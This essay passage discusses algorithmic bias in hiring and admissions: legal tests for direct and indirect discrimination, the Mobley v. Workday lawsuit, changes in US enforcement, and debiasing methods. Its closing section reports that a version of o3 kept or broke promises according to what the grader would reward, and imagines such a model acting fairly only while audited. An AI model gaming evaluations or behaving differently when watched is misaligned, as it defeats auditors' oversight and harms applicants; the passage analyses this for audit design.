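Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have known about. Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a model to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. They apparently expected no harm, but they could have learned from plenty of published work what was wrong with Francis Galton's nineteenth-century eugenics and with treating convictions as an unbiased record of crime. By the same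 standard, MatGPT's developers were negligent if they knew that most of the successful students in their records were men and never compared the scores of men and women, and reckless if they made the comparison, found the gap and sold the program anyway.

The administrator who sends Mary her letter sees only the number 0.41, and has little to answer for unless she had some reason to doubt it. The university has more, because it chose the program, set the threshold and could have asked for an audit. Lee-Stronach goes further and argues that where the background is structurally unjust, relying on algorithms is itself procedurally unjust, because algorithms can't model well enough which cases are relevantly similar. That takes human deliberation. If this is right, Mary can complain that the university left the decision to a program, however careful the developers were. (Human deliberation also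 produced Mr T, so it can't be a sufficient safeguard.)

Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, worries that anger at software lets managers escape blame. Logg discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and scrapped. It had learned from past hiring decisions to mark down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Logg compares blaming the tool to blaming a mirror for a bruise on your forehead. This is a good point about the managers, but the comparison understates the harm such a tool can do, because a company that used it would turn down more women.

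Sometimes a system is biased even though everyone took reasonable care. The developers who drew an unlucky random sample from the small fishing town may have had no way of noticing that it was unrepresentative. Applicants from the town would then have nobody to resent, but they could still insist that the university rescore their files. Similarly, a bank whose software paid a customer too little interest owes her the difference even if the mistake was nobody's fault.

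### One hiring model under two legal systems

Suppose an engineering firm trains a screening model on its past hires, and nobody at the firm wants to exclude women. The model passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. It could do this in two ways. The *sex model* takes sex as an input and has learned to deduct points for women. The *career-break model* doesn't take sex as an input, but it deducts points for any career break of more than a year, which more women than men have taken.

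In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs hiring, prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate treatment requires intent, but not hostility. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department had made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct and the department had nothing against women, but the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated by sex. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, observes that employers who rely on such statistics need not have objectionable attitudes or false beliefs, and considers it reasonable for them to take useful statistics into account, but the Court's ruling shows that this isn't always a defence.

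Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the law to an employer's diploma and test requirements without requiring proof of a discriminatory motive. Applicants must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can reply that the practice serves a business need, and the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Since 1978 the federal rule of thumb has been that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the women's rate is three-fifths (30/50) of the men's.

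Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes a similar division. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot* gives the example of a workplace ban on headgear, which would disadvantage Muslim, Jewish and Sikh employees although it applies to everyone.

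In Britain, direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In 1985 Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh council. She got in free and he paid 75p, because the council let in people of state pension age free, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help pensioners. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three to two that the council had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

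| Test | The sex model | The career-break model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Probably, if the firm knows about the deduction | Only if the firm uses career breaks in order to exclude women |
| Disparate impact (US) | Yes, unless the firm shows a business need and there is no better alternative | The same |
| Direct discrimination (Britain) | Yes, whatever the firm knew or wanted | Generally not |
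| Indirect discrimination (Britain) | Direct discrimination already covers it | Yes, unless the firm can justify the rule |

The least certain entry is disparate treatment by a firm that doesn't know what its model has learned. A lawyer could argue that the firm showed intent by choosing a formula with a column for sex, or that it couldn't have intended a deduction it didn't know about. In Britain, the firm's ignorance wouldn't help it. The difficulty of explaining a complicated model wouldn't help either, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that people who allege indirect discrimination need not show why a test disadvantages their group.

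### Whether a model can discriminate directly

Lawyers have mostly treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that this focus is too narrow, and that some common forms might be direct discrimination. For example, a model might rely on a criterion tied as closely to sex as pension age was in the Eastleigh case. A manager's prejudice might also enter the decision through ratings used as training labels.

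*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on EU law, proposes a two-part test for direct discrimination. The first part, *proxy capacity*, requires that something in the model can stand in for the protected characteristic. The second, *proxy use*, requires that the model's decisions actually rely on that proxy. A model could have the capacity without the use if its inputs revealed sex but its scores didn't depend on that information. The law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, so a company couldn't defend a model that met the test by showing that it predicts well.

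Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, hold that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. This account would exclude models, which don't regard anything as a factor in favour of anything. But it fits the Eastleigh ruling badly, because the council didn't regard being male as a reason to charge Mr James either. The argument of Adams-Prassl and colleagues describes British law better, while Campbell and Smith's account better explains why Mr T's conduct seems worse than the council's.

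### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She warned that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law.

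In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age claim and reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, and says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

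Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a case have mostly been rejected or heard nothing wherever they applied, so their reports can't show whether the feature made rejection more common. Finding out would require comparing rejection rates by age with the feature on and off. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, and for that reason, the company says, the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age.

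### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, Mobley's case has depended largely on disparate impact, which the federal government has been abandoning. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid relying on it as far as possible. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal hiring guidelines were unconstitutional because they ignored an employer's likely intent. The office reads the law as covering a practice only if there is a significant chance that the practice reflects deliberate discrimination. It would also presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job.

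The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to rescind its 1978 selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes that disparate-impact liability remains because it is part of Title VII. Applicants can therefore still sue, and courts need not accept the Justice Department's reading.

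This matters more for models than for people, because federal agencies that look only for likely intent could still pursue Mr T but would have little interest in the career-break model. The commission also voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), so it will have less evidence of disparities. Some states are moving the other way. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

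### Whether models are easier to repair than people

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compares two studies of racial bias that he worked on. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with black-sounding names. The study took months and showed bias on average, but not which firms were responsible.

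The other study examined an algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of sickness. Because American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs. The researchers found this by comparing its scores with patients' records, and built a prototype that predicted health more directly. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help. In a trial with the manufacturer, a revised score reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

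Results for people are much less encouraging. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine short interventions against implicit racial preferences on 6,321 participants, using the Implicit Association Test. In one, participants read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a black man rescues them. The story had reduced the preference by about half a standard deviation in earlier tests. All nine reduced the preference immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 492 studies, which had 87,418 participants in total. They found that effects on implicit measures were often below 0.3 standard deviations and that changes in behaviour were generally trivial.

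Longer programmes may do more, though perhaps not by changing implicit associations. In a 2017 study of a course that teaches people to treat prejudice as a habit, Forscher and colleagues found no lasting advantage on the implicit test. But two years later, former participants were more likely than others to object publicly to an essay that defended stereotyping.

Mullainathan's conclusion is probably right for cases like the health algorithm, but the comparison isn't quite fair to people. The researchers repaired the algorithm by giving it a different quantity to predict, while the psychologists tried to change associations that people had built up over a lifetime. An employer can also change the task it gives people, for example by removing names from CVs. A manager who never sees the names can't prefer Brendan to Jamal because of them, whatever he associates with each.

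The health algorithm was also a favourable case, because the researchers had its scores, the patients' race and a better measure of sickness, while Mobley's lawyers don't even have the applicants' ages. Mullainathan says his optimism depends on regulation that the United States lacked, including a requirement to store training data and an agency with skilled auditors.

### Repairs that only hide the bias

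Some repairs hide much of a bias instead of removing it. One method for word embeddings removes the direction that separates "he" from "she", so that "nurse" is no closer to one than to the other. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 words most associated with men before the repair and the 500 most associated with women, and had a program sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 99.9 per cent of the words before the repair and 92.5 per cent afterwards. "Nurse", for example, was still close to other stereotypically female words.

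Repairs can also help only some members of a group. Lab Manager's *Algorithms for Hiring* describes research by Maria De-Arteaga on programs that predict people's occupations. Even after a repair, a program might be less likely to recognise a female surgeon if she used words it associated with women, such as "empowerment". Suppose a repaired program recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons and 80 of 100 female ones. It would pass a test that compared the sexes, even if it recognised 58 of the 60 women who write like the men and only 22 of the other 40. De-Arteaga found that adjusting a model's outputs after training, the easiest kind of repair, did not reduce this problem.

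The law rules out some repairs that would work. A college's model could offset a test's unfairness to northerners by adding points to their scores, but an American employer that did the same for women would risk a lawsuit, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. The employer would instead have to change the test, the training data or the outcome the model predicts.

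Correcting a model may also require changing how people make the decisions it learns from. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automating Automaticity* that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so the conditions in which people choose can affect how biased the resulting algorithm is. Algorithms can also help people see their own biases, and Logg's comparison with a mirror suits this use. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* reports that people recognise more of their biases in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions are identical.

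### What a motive changes after the repair

If Mary's score is too low, the university should correct it whether the error came from Mr T's contempt or from MatGPT's weights. The source of the error matters more when the university tries to prevent the next one. If the university bans Mr T from considering sex, he might use competition prizes as a pretext for continuing to score women lower. If it retrains MatGPT without the sex column, the model may also come to rely on prizes, but unlike Mr T, it cannot behave better just because an auditor is watching.

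That assumption is less safe for a model like the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader would reward. If such a model believed an audit was a graded test, it might treat men and women alike only during the audit. Auditors would then need to vary what the model believes about the grading as well as the applicant's sex.

The threat of dismissal might make Mr T more careful, but no threat would change MatGPT's weights. The developers or the university would have to pay any fine, and they do have motives, including one for not looking for a bias that would be expensive to repair.
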